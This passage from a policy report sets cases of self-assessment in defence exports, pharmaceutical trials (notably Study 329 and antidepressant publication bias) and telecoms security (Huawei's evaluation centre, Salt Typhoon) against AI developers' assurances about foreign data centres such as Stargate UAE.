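| Boeing, 2024 | $51 million | $24 million |
| RTX, 2024 | $200 million | $100 million |

Under the State Department's *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc*, the department had to approve the official's appointment. The official could not have worked for Loral before and had to promise never to do so afterwards, which removed the temptation to please a future employer. The official had full access to staff and records, and could take any disagreement straight to the board or the department.

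But Loral's president chose the official and Loral paid the salary. The official reported day to day to Loral's top lawyer, and a Loral employee was to take over after two years. Like the auditors in the experiments, such an official may come to favour the company that hired them, and State Department approval probably doesn't remove the problem. The official's reports went to Loral and the department, and the agreement did not require anyone to publish them.

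Another condition depended less on the official's judgement. Loral had to build a computer system holding all the technical data it gave to foreigners, and let the State and Defense Departments search it remotely and read the documents themselves.

The 2024 settlements are similar. Malay Mail (2024) reports that Boeing had to hire an outside official for at least two years and undergo two external audits. RTX's official also serves for at least two years, SOFX reports. RTX had 15 months to check the classification of all the defence articles it makes, so it had to look for its own remaining errors.

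### How far the comparison goes

| | Defence exports | An AI developer's deal abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The exporter, unless it asks for a ruling or a licence | The developer, except where its chips need a licence |
| Who pays for the assessment? | The exporter, even when the official comes from outside | The developer |
| Who sees the raw evidence? | The exporter, and officials after a disclosure or settlement | The developer and its partners, and officials if a licence allows it |
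| Who can refuse? | The State Department or BIS, if the company applies | BIS for chips, but no single body for the whole deal |
| What does an error cost the company? | A fine, an imposed official and possibly a ban on exporting | Often nothing, unless it breaks export law or misleads investors |

An export ban would hurt a company far more than a fine, but the State Department would struggle to ban RTX from exporting because the United States and its allies need its missiles. As governments come to depend on their models, frontier AI developers may gain the same protection.

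The munitions list makes a defence company's classification errors easier to prove, because an official can check a wiring board against the list years later. No such list exists for investor leverage or for a site's exposure to missiles. An AI developer that misjudges one of these risks has usually broken no rule, so it has no violation to disclose and faces no penalty for keeping quiet.

A list for AI deals would still leave a lot to judgement. RTX's staff misread the term "specially designed" for years, and Loral's case depended on whether advice counted as a service. Many questions about a foreign data centre resemble Loral's, because they concern what a partner could learn or do with American help.

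Defence companies also classify their products in private, and they seldom need to convince the public that a circuit board is harmless. AI developers give their assurances to voters, customers and investors, who can't order an audit. The nearest equivalent among defence companies is Loral and Hughes's public statements about the rocket review, which the State Department could check against the companies' own documents.

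## Drug companies testing their own drugs

Drug companies run or pay for most tests of their own products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials. A typical trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparator, which is either a rival drug or a placebo with no active ingredient. Blinding keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which. Medicine has thousands of such trials, and most published reports name the funder. Researchers can therefore compare the trials that a drug's maker paid for with the rest, which nobody can do for export classifications.

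### Trials that the maker paid for

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that had made this comparison. They wrote it for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the review's main results. A ratio above 1 means a finding was more common in studies with industry sponsors.

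| Finding | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or device worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusion favoured it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The results on harm favoured it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| The blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would. The sponsored trials were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and their blinding was better. The result on harm is too uncertain to support a conclusion because it rests on only four papers. This limits the comparison with AI, since developers' assurances are about danger, not how well a product works.

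An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found a larger difference. The odds of a result that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded studies as in others. If 50 in 100 other trials had favourable results, about 80 in 100 company-funded trials would. None of the 13 papers that examined methods found that company-funded studies used poorer ones.

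Some of this has an innocent explanation. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a trial will try to pick a drug that works, so its trials should succeed more often even if nobody is biased. Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

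Oostrom repeated this comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker funded the trial than when it was compared with the same drug without its maker's funding. The gap was 39% for pairs of drugs that researchers had also tested without any company's involvement, and 83% for pairs tested only in company-sponsored trials. We would expect a larger gap in the second group if financial interest is the cause, because the comparison is then between trials biased toward one drug and trials biased toward its competitor.

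Companies also tended to fund trials of better drugs, so Cochrane's ratios reflect both bias and good choices about what to test. But those choices can't easily explain Oostrom's result, because the drugs are the same in both groups.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Researchers who grade a trial's quality check whether patients were assigned to drugs at random, whether anyone could have guessed the assignments, and how many patients dropped out. A company-sponsored trial can pass all these checks because most decisions that help the sponsor come before patients enroll or after the trial ends.

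A company can test its drug against a weak comparator. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. A doctor couldn't learn from any of these comparisons whether a competitor's drug was better. Oostrom also found that sponsors tested their drugs against less effective rivals.

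A company can also make a rival's drug look worse by giving patients too little of it, which makes it seem ineffective, or too much, which causes more side effects. Farsetta's *Beware Industry-Funded Researchers on Drugs* describes an analysis of company-funded trials that compared five new antipsychotics with one another. In nine out of ten trials, the sponsor's drug came out best. These results can't all be right, since each drug beat its rivals in its own maker's trials. Some of the companies had given patients too low a dose of the competitor's drug.

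An endpoint is an outcome a trial measures, such as a score on a depression scale. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures eight independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one will look like a success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 28 outcomes, it is 76%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers these figures, but a company that can choose its endpoint after seeing the data will often find one that makes the drug look effective.

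Finally, the company can decide not to publish a trial. Oostrom estimated that this explains between half and nine tenths of the sponsorship effect, on the strong assumption that the trials nobody can find resemble the 77 unpublished ones in the data. Differences in measurable features such as dose, length and the patients' ages explained about 4%, with a wide margin of error. Oostrom deliberately held the comparator constant, so these results don't rule out that companies choose weak comparators.

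### The same trials in two places

Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials when they seek approval for a new drug. They have more freedom over what they send to journals. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the results sent to the FDA with those published in journals for 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison for four newer antidepressants.

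| | Older drugs, approved 1987–2002 | Newer drugs, approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Unsuccessful trials that the journals reported as such | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Size of the drugs' effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Size of the drugs' effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Each of the older antidepressants had a smaller effect in the FDA's files than in the journals, by between 10% and 41%, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. The effect is the difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, measured in standard deviations. Results from 23 of the 74 trials never appeared in a journal. More than nine in ten of the published trials looked successful, but the FDA had judged only about half of all 74 successful.

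These counts let us roughly repeat the Bayes calculation with real assurances instead of invented ones. For the older drugs, companies published 36 of the 37 successful trials as successes, and about 11 of the 37 others. A favourable article was therefore about 3.3 times as likely after a successful trial as after any other. For the newer drugs, companies published all 15 successful trials as successes, and 2 of the 15 others, a ratio of 7.5. Both ratios are well above the 1.2 for the imaginary AI developer. But a drug company with a failed trial could say nothing, while a developer that has announced a data centre can hardly avoid questions about its safety.

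The newer figures suggest that reporting improved, though they come from only four drugs. The gap in effect size disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, and they found no misreporting for the two newest drugs.

The problem persists. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), the physician Kevin Kennedy describes a trial of Auvelity, a more recent antidepressant, that the FDA had judged negative but the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published as a clear success. He reports spending more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial records and legal filings to establish this, which few journal readers would do.

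### Study 329

In Study 329, which ran from 1994 to 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 adolescents with major depression. The company randomly assigned them to take paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a leading journal of child psychiatry that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

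The trial's protocol, the plan the company wrote beforehand, named two main outcomes: the fall in a patient's score on a standard depression scale, and the share of patients who improved by a set amount. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the protocol and the original data. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The difference of 1.6 was well short of the four points the protocol defined as meaningful, and chance could easily have produced it. Paroxetine did no better on the other main outcome or on any of the protocol's secondary outcomes.

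The favorable results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that the protocol had never mentioned. The company said it had added them to an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document confirming this but did not get one.

The harms are more relevant to a judgement of risk. The number of patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour depended on who was counting.

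| Who counted | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 1 |
| The company's full report | 7 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 2 |

The company's coding system had put most of these cases under "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. Keller and colleagues also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under the heading "nervous system". Headaches and dizziness were also common on the placebo, so the combined figures hid most of the difference in psychiatric problems between paroxetine and the placebo. Le Noury and colleagues separated the psychiatric events from the rest and counted 103 on paroxetine and 24 on the placebo. The 2001 article also left out any side effect that affected fewer than 5% of patients, a rule that can hide rare and serious ones.

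The comparison with imipramine may have made paroxetine's side effects look milder than they were. The adolescents given imipramine took an average of 206 milligrams a day, compared with 140 in the adult trials that the company had submitted for paroxetine's approval. Nearly a third of them dropped out because of side effects, many involving the heart.

The article misled readers through its choice of outcomes, headings and thresholds, without needing to falsify any numbers. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their results on effectiveness and those in the company's own report. An AI developer could mislead in a similar way by describing a site's locks accurately but leaving out who its partner's customers are.

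GSK maintained that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". That may be true of some of the 22 authors, since laboratory experiments show how easily interest distorts honest judgement. But an internal document that became public in 2004 showed that company staff knew the trial had not found paroxetine effective, and that they planned to publish the favourable parts. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft of the article, with limited input from the named authors, and that the company sent copies to doctors. The named authors deny that anyone ghostwrote the article.

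The critics had competing interests too. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another to analyse the company's documents. They also made judgement calls, and acknowledged that coding a few cases differently would change the suicide figures. The main difference from the 2001 article is that they posted their data and working notes, so anyone who suspects bias can recount the cases.

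GSK paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges that included illegally promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, 24 years after publication and three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because it did not meet the terms of the consumer protection law it relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal was still reviewing the article then.

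### Letting someone else see the data

The FDA can check a company's results itself instead of relying on the company's summary. It receives the protocol before a trial starts, so the company can't easily hide the trial or switch its endpoint. It also asks for data on individual patients so that its own statisticians can redo the analysis.

Companies seem to report trial results more accurately to people who can check the data. GSK told the FDA, which had this access, that Study 329 was negative, and the FDA agreed. But the company's article for doctors, who could not check the data, called the drug effective.

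But the FDA's knowledge did little to help patients at first. The agency never approved Paxil for adolescents, yet American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and many relied on the published article. When a regulator sees all the data but publishes little of it, the data can inform the regulator's own decisions but not those of doctors. In October 2004, more than three years after the article appeared, the FDA ordered a prominent warning on antidepressants about suicidal behaviour in young people.

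Outside researchers still struggle to get such data. GSK let Le Noury and colleagues read about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote computer system so slow that effectively only one person could do the work. They got through the records of 93 patients, a third of the total, and found at least 1,000 pages missing. Those records contained 23 side effects on paroxetine that the company had not copied into its list. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that only 5 of 409 prominent company-funded trials simply made their data available to others.

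### Registering trials in advance

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its investigators entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. The entry names the main outcome, so readers can later see whether the investigators left the trial unpublished or changed that outcome. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post their results.

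In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered, only two did. Almost half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers in the earlier period might have presented as the main result.

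Kaplan and Irvin's trials had public funding, so the drop doesn't measure commercial bias. It suggests that researchers who merely hope for a result also need something to hold them to their plans. Other things also changed around 2000, including ordinary treatment for heart disease, which had improved and left new treatments less room to help.

Oostrom found that the advantage drugs had in their makers' trials was significantly smaller after 2005, and probably smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Turner and colleagues think registration was a major reason that the reporting of antidepressant trials improved, but point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement without it.

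Enforcement is the weak point of the rules on registering trials and posting their results. Turner and colleagues reported that the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected from sponsors who had not posted results, and that many journals still published trials that were registered late or not at all.

### Committees that can stop a trial

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The committee knows which patients are taking the drug, but the company and its investigators do not. If too many patients on the drug are dying, or if the drug is already clearly working, the committee can recommend stopping the trial.

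In December 2006, an outside committee monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of the others. The trial had about 15,000 participants. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and hoped it would replace the company's best-selling medicine, but it stopped the trial and abandoned the drug at once. It would have been hard for Pfizer to continue, because outsiders had the death counts and going on would have exposed the company to ruinous lawsuits.

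Most of the evidence for monitoring committees comes from cases like this. Nearly all large trials that measure deaths have a committee, so there are few similar trials without one to compare them with. The sponsor also usually chooses and pays the members, who may want to work for it again. A committee's authority ends with the trial, so one could have monitored Study 329 from start to finish and had no say in which outcomes the article reported.

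### A regulator that industry pays for

Since 1992, Congress has let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and such fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency accepts target dates for its decisions. Every five years it negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress renews the law.

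Critics argue that the FDA has come to treat companies as its clients. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff replied that the agency's own records did not show this pattern.

There is also a good case for the fees. A company pays the same amount whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. Before the fees began in 1992, reviews often took more than two years, and some patients died waiting for drugs that worked. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

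The critics have a stronger case against the negotiations than against the fees. A tax on all drug companies, with Congress setting the amount and the review deadlines, would raise the same money without giving the industry a regular chance to bargain with its regulator. Deadlines can also affect judgement no matter who pays for the review, because a reviewer short of time may find it easier to approve a drug than to write up the reasons for refusing it.

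### Where the comparison breaks down

How well the system works depends on whether the company needs the FDA's permission. Adolescents could take Paxil without the company getting new permission, because the drug was already on sale for adults.

| | A use that the company wants approved | An unapproved use, such as Paxil for adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the drug? | The company, and then the FDA | Mostly the company |
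| Who pays for the assessment? | The company, including much of the cost of the FDA's review | The company |
| Who sees the raw evidence? | The company and the FDA | The company, the FDA if it receives the trial, and outsiders only if the company agrees or a court insists |
| Who can refuse? | The FDA | Each doctor, who may know only the published article |
| What does an error cost the company? | Rejection, or withdrawal and lawsuits later | Perhaps a settlement, many years later |

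An AI developer's foreign deals partly resemble a drug's approved use and partly its unapproved use. The chips need a licence, but the public has to rely mostly on the developer's announcements to judge investor leverage and the danger of missile attack.

The most important difference is that drug trials produce counts that can be compared. In Study 329, 87 patients took a placebo, and their results showed what would have happened without the drug. Oostrom could compare hundreds of trials, and one misleading article stood out against many others. Stargate UAE is a single site with no comparison site, so even five years without a known theft would prove little about its defences.

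Secrecy is also harder for AI developers to avoid. GSK could remove patients' names from its records and let critics read them, but a developer can't safely redact and share a data centre's security plan. A site assessment also goes out of date faster than a drug trial, because a drug that works this year will usually work next year, while a spy who fails to get into a building can study its defences and try again.

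Some parts of a deal can still be checked by counting. An inspector can compare the number of chips in a building with the number on the licence, and a developer can hire hackers to attack the site and record how often they get in. If the developer announced these tests in advance and defined failure for each, it would be harder to leave out the ones it failed, as antidepressant makers did with 22 of their 37 unsuccessful trials.

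## Telecoms firms vouching for their own networks

Phone networks are a closer parallel to foreign data centres than drugs are, because the main danger to both networks and data centres is that a hostile state gets in. A skilled intruder can stay hidden for years. Britain let the Chinese equipment maker Huawei pay for inspections of its own products, but gave officials growing control over the inspections. The United States relied more on signed agreements and on the word of the carriers, the companies that run the networks.

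### BT's Chinese supplier

In 2003 BT, Britain's former phone monopoly, invited bids to equip a £10 billion upgrade of its network. Huawei, whose founder had been an officer in the Chinese army, was one of the interested companies. It denied any direct link to the Chinese government or military. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, describes what followed.

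BT told officials about Huawei's interest that year, although no general rule required it to. The officials first concluded they had no legal power to block the contract. The Cabinet Office later admitted that a 1984 law did give the government that power, but using it might have damaged trade with China and cost hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation to BT. In 2004 a senior official wrote that BT would "have to take its own commercial decision on such matters". BT gave Huawei the contract in December 2005.

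Nobody told ministers about the security concerns until January 2006. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, had discussed the contract with BT, but only its effect on competition, and her officials did not take the chance to mention security.

BT handled the risk better than the officials did. It had a commercial interest in choosing its own supplier, yet it reported the risk early. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said that BT had willingly spent significant money and staff time on managing it. But the officials BT warned were themselves worried about trade and compensation, and they kept the warning from the people with the authority to refuse.

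### An inspection centre on Huawei's payroll

By 2010 other British carriers were using Huawei's equipment too, and the government persuaded the company to open a centre that would search the equipment for weaknesses. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who were British and had security clearance. Until the parliamentary committee asked, it had wrongly assumed that GCHQ ran the centre.

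The centre started slowly. It needed Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of a program, but Huawei only began releasing all the necessary code in March 2012. GCHQ reported that senior Huawei staff sometimes tried to reduce the cost of the arrangement. Two of the five carriers that used Huawei's equipment did not use the centre.

In 2013 the committee called this "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. GCHQ replied that the centre's director, a former GCHQ deputy director, controlled the budget and hiring, and that nobody in China decided the technical staff's pay or promotion. As Huawei employees, the staff could also search the company's internal database of known defects, which outsiders almost never see. The committee was not persuaded, because Huawei's commercial reasons for hiding that database from other companies did not apply to GCHQ.

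The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the dispute. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a summary of his review, accepts that the arrangement "appeared to create conflicts of interest" but concludes that it was the best way to keep full access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. Darroch left the staff with Huawei and recommended more official control over their work, including an oversight board, which the government set up in 2014. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over the government's side of the arrangement.

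| Task | Who controlled it after the review |
|---|---|
| Paying for the centre and employing its staff | Huawei |
| Security clearance of staff | The government |
| Appointing senior staff | GCHQ, in consultation with Huawei |
| Approving the list of products to test | The NCSC |
| Receiving the results | The carriers, the NCSC and Huawei |
| Auditing the centre's independence | Ernst & Young, at the government's expense |
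| Reporting each year on the centre and the remaining risk | The oversight board, with a GCHQ executive as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy |

### What the inspectors found

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance" that they had been.

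The change was mainly due to a problem with how Huawei built its software. A computer converts source code into a binary, the version that runs on a machine. The centre read the source code, but it could not confirm that the binaries in British networks came from that code. Huawei and the centre tried hard to fix this for four products. By mid-2018 they could reliably rebuild one, but no British carrier could install that version.

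The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* was harsher. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to carriers, including basic errors such as default passwords. The centre also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, and the second was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The first version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four editions. The second had only six copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006.

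Huawei's own rules told programmers to avoid certain unsafe functions for copying data in memory. In some places, they had written a function with "safe" in its name that simply called the unsafe one. An auditor who checked only the functions' names would have thought the programmers were following the rules. The board suspected that some programmers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board called this "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities" and pointed out that similar promises, going back to a 2012 paper on cyber security, had produced no discernible improvement. Huawei had published that paper to answer suspicions about its links to the Chinese state.

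Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report confirmed there were no backdoors, or secret entrances, in its equipment, but the report did not confirm this. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the Chinese state was responsible for the defects the centre had found. The inspectors could not have ruled out a backdoor because they could not match the code they read to the programs running in the networks.

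### Why Huawei's money did not keep them quiet

Inspectors on Huawei's payroll produced some of the most damaging public evidence about its engineering, even though the auditing experiments suggest they would go easy on the company. The likely reason they didn't is that Huawei controlled little besides the money. Inspectors could not have chosen easier products or kept the results from carriers, even if they had wanted to please headquarters. Staff also needed government clearance to keep their jobs, and several had come from government, so their professional reputations depended at least as much on GCHQ as on Huawei.

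Huawei also had a reason to tolerate criticism, because it wanted to show other governments that a Western intelligence agency had examined its equipment. Closing the centre would have looked like an admission of guilt. Sloppy code was a much less harmful finding than espionage, and Huawei could even present the finding as proof of openness. The centre's record therefore doesn't show how its staff would have fared if they had found a deliberate backdoor.

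Huawei could still slow the work down. In 2016 the centre reported that Huawei managed its source code and build tools poorly, an area where the government had first demanded improvements in 2010. Huawei rejected the report, but the board later found that it had been right and that the problems extended across the company's products. The board's confidence in 2016 now looks too high, perhaps because it did not yet know how widespread the problems were.

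Ernst & Young's audits repeatedly found no major concern about the centre's independence, but they covered matters such as budgets, hiring and the delivery of code. The board had told the auditors not to judge the quality of the testing or whether the arrangement was appropriate. The auditors did find, in two successive years, that Huawei had sometimes delivered equipment or code late.

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), a contractual matter in 2020 limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. Huawei was also late in issuing the letter that authorised the centre to operate independently in 2021. The board insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice, but the episode shows that even a well-protected assessor can run into difficulty when it depends on the assessed company for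 contracts and authorisation.

### The 2020 ban

For most of this period, Britain acted as if it could manage the risk. In January 2020 the government planned to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer get chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the NCSC could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

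On 14 July 2020 the UK government told carriers to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected that this order and its January decision would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The US had been pressing for a ban, so politics probably influenced the order as well as engineering.

The centre's findings did not directly cause the ban. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says the board's next report, published that autumn, repeated the limited assurance. But the board still considered the risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The centre did help officials understand what new parts would mean. The board had warned in 2019 that products unfamiliar to the inspectors would be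 harder to manage, because much of Britain's protection came from knowing the old equipment's faults in detail.

### Chinese carriers and two visits in a decade

Three carriers owned by the Chinese state had operated in the United States for nearly 20 years with permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. Team Telecom, an informal group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, signed security agreements with China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2007 and with a smaller company, ComNet, in 2009. It had no such agreement with the third carrier, China Unicom Americas.

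In June 2020 a Senate subcommittee reported that Team Telecom had visited each of the two companies only twice in more than ten years. The group had a handful of staff and no legal basis of its own until a presidential order that April. For most of that time, officials depended on the carriers to say whether they were keeping their promises.

After looking more closely, the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC in April 2020 to revoke China Telecom's permission. They accused the company of breaching its agreement and making inaccurate statements about where it stored American customers' records. China Telecom denied wrongdoing, but the FCC revoked its permission in October 2021 and did the same to the other two carriers the following year. A mitigation agreement for an AI investment would be worth relying on only if officials checked compliance much more often than they did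 with these carriers.

### T-Mobile's late reports

In 2018 T-Mobile US, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed a security agreement with CFIUS, the foreign investment committee, so that it could merge with Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching that agreement. Between August 2020 and June 2021, the company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly.

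CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security, but the company gave a milder account. Sweeting's *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* reports that technical problems during the merger had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. T-Mobile said the data had stayed within the law enforcement community and nobody had breached its systems.

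Both accounts could be accurate, since a list of people the police are watching can be sensitive even if it only reaches the wrong police force. But T-Mobile's explanation doesn't excuse the late reports. CFIUS said the delay held up its efforts to investigate and limit any harm. A company that considers an incident minor is likely to report it slowly, which is why the agreement did not leave that judgement to T-Mobile.

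The fine was the largest CFIUS had ever imposed, and BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog CFIUS Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) notes that naming the company broke with the committee's usual secrecy. But T-Mobile took in about $79 billion in 2023, so the fine equaled roughly seven hours of revenue. CFIUS had also been slow to use fines, and lists only two from 2018 to 2022, worth $1.75 million together.

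Another CFIUS case from 2024 is more relevant to foreign investors. An unnamed company had agreed to have a security director and a board committee oversee its promises, but the agreement relied on directors whom the majority shareholders could remove. Those shareholders arranged the removal of all the independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and the committee defunct. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million.

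### Salt Typhoon

The largest known failure involved mainly American-owned companies. In the autumn of 2024, news broke that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into major carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The hackers had taken records of who called whom, listened to some calls by political figures, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A White House official said that at one carrier, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

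Chinese spies got into the biggest American carriers even though those carriers had hardly any equipment from Huawei, the suspect supplier. The same could happen to an AI developer that chose its foreign partners carefully but protected its own accounts badly.

In late December AT&T said it saw no activity by state hackers in its networks. Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this. An outside firm's confirmation is better evidence than a company's word, but only if others can read the firm's findings. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell said AT&T and Verizon were blocking the release of security assessments by Mandiant, a firm that investigates hacking. The assessments might contain details that would help attackers, but that is a weak reason to withhold them from senators, who regularly handle secrets.

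### A security duty that lasted ten months

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed making them certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. The carriers would still have assessed themselves, but a false certification could have brought penalties.

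Trade associations for the wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reconsider. They argued that the law concerned only wiretaps inside a carrier's own switching equipment, that the FCC had stretched it to whole networks without proper consultation, and that the ruling did not specify what carriers had to do. They also said that voluntary cooperation with the government worked better than rules, which would divert security staff to paperwork.

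In November 2025 the FCC, now with a Republican majority, voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, considered the ruling unlawful and ineffective. He said carriers had already agreed to fix known flaws faster, tighten access to their systems, hunt for intruders and share more information. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that the FCC was putting nothing enforceable in their place.

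The carriers' legal argument may well be right, and any lawyer can test it against the text of the 1994 law. Their promises are harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a carrier has tightened access to its routers. The carriers' interest in avoiding regulation counts against taking those promises on trust, and so does their track record. They had just successfully opposed a rule that would have made them certify their plans, and they had failed to notice, or to stop, one of the worst intrusions in American history.

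### Banbury and Abu Dhabi

| | Huawei's equipment in Britain | An American carrier's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The centre's staff and the NCSC | The carrier |
| Who pays for the assessment? | Huawei for the testing, the government for the audits | The carrier |
| Who sees the raw evidence? | The centre and the NCSC, while carriers get the results | The carrier and the firms it hires, and officials if an agreement or investigation requires it |
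| Who can refuse? | At first mainly the carriers, and ministers under a 2021 law | The FCC and CFIUS where there are foreign owners, but nobody approves an American carrier's security as a whole |
| What does an error cost the company? | Repairs, embarrassment and perhaps lost sales | Repairs, and a fine if it breaks an agreement |

AI developers can't publish a data centre's security plan, just as Huawei couldn't publish its source code. But Huawei's evaluation centre let vetted inspectors study secret material, and the public got a frank account of the results. The 2019 report by the centre's oversight board had no confidential annex. It gave the number and type of flaws without revealing where an attacker could find them. An inspector of Stargate UAE could publish findings in much the same way.

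The Banbury inspectors, however, could test copies of Huawei's equipment in their own building, and what they learned applied to every network that used it. An inspector in Abu Dhabi would have to visit the site, and would also need to know who the partner's customers were and who was renting the chips, which testing a copy of the equipment would not show.

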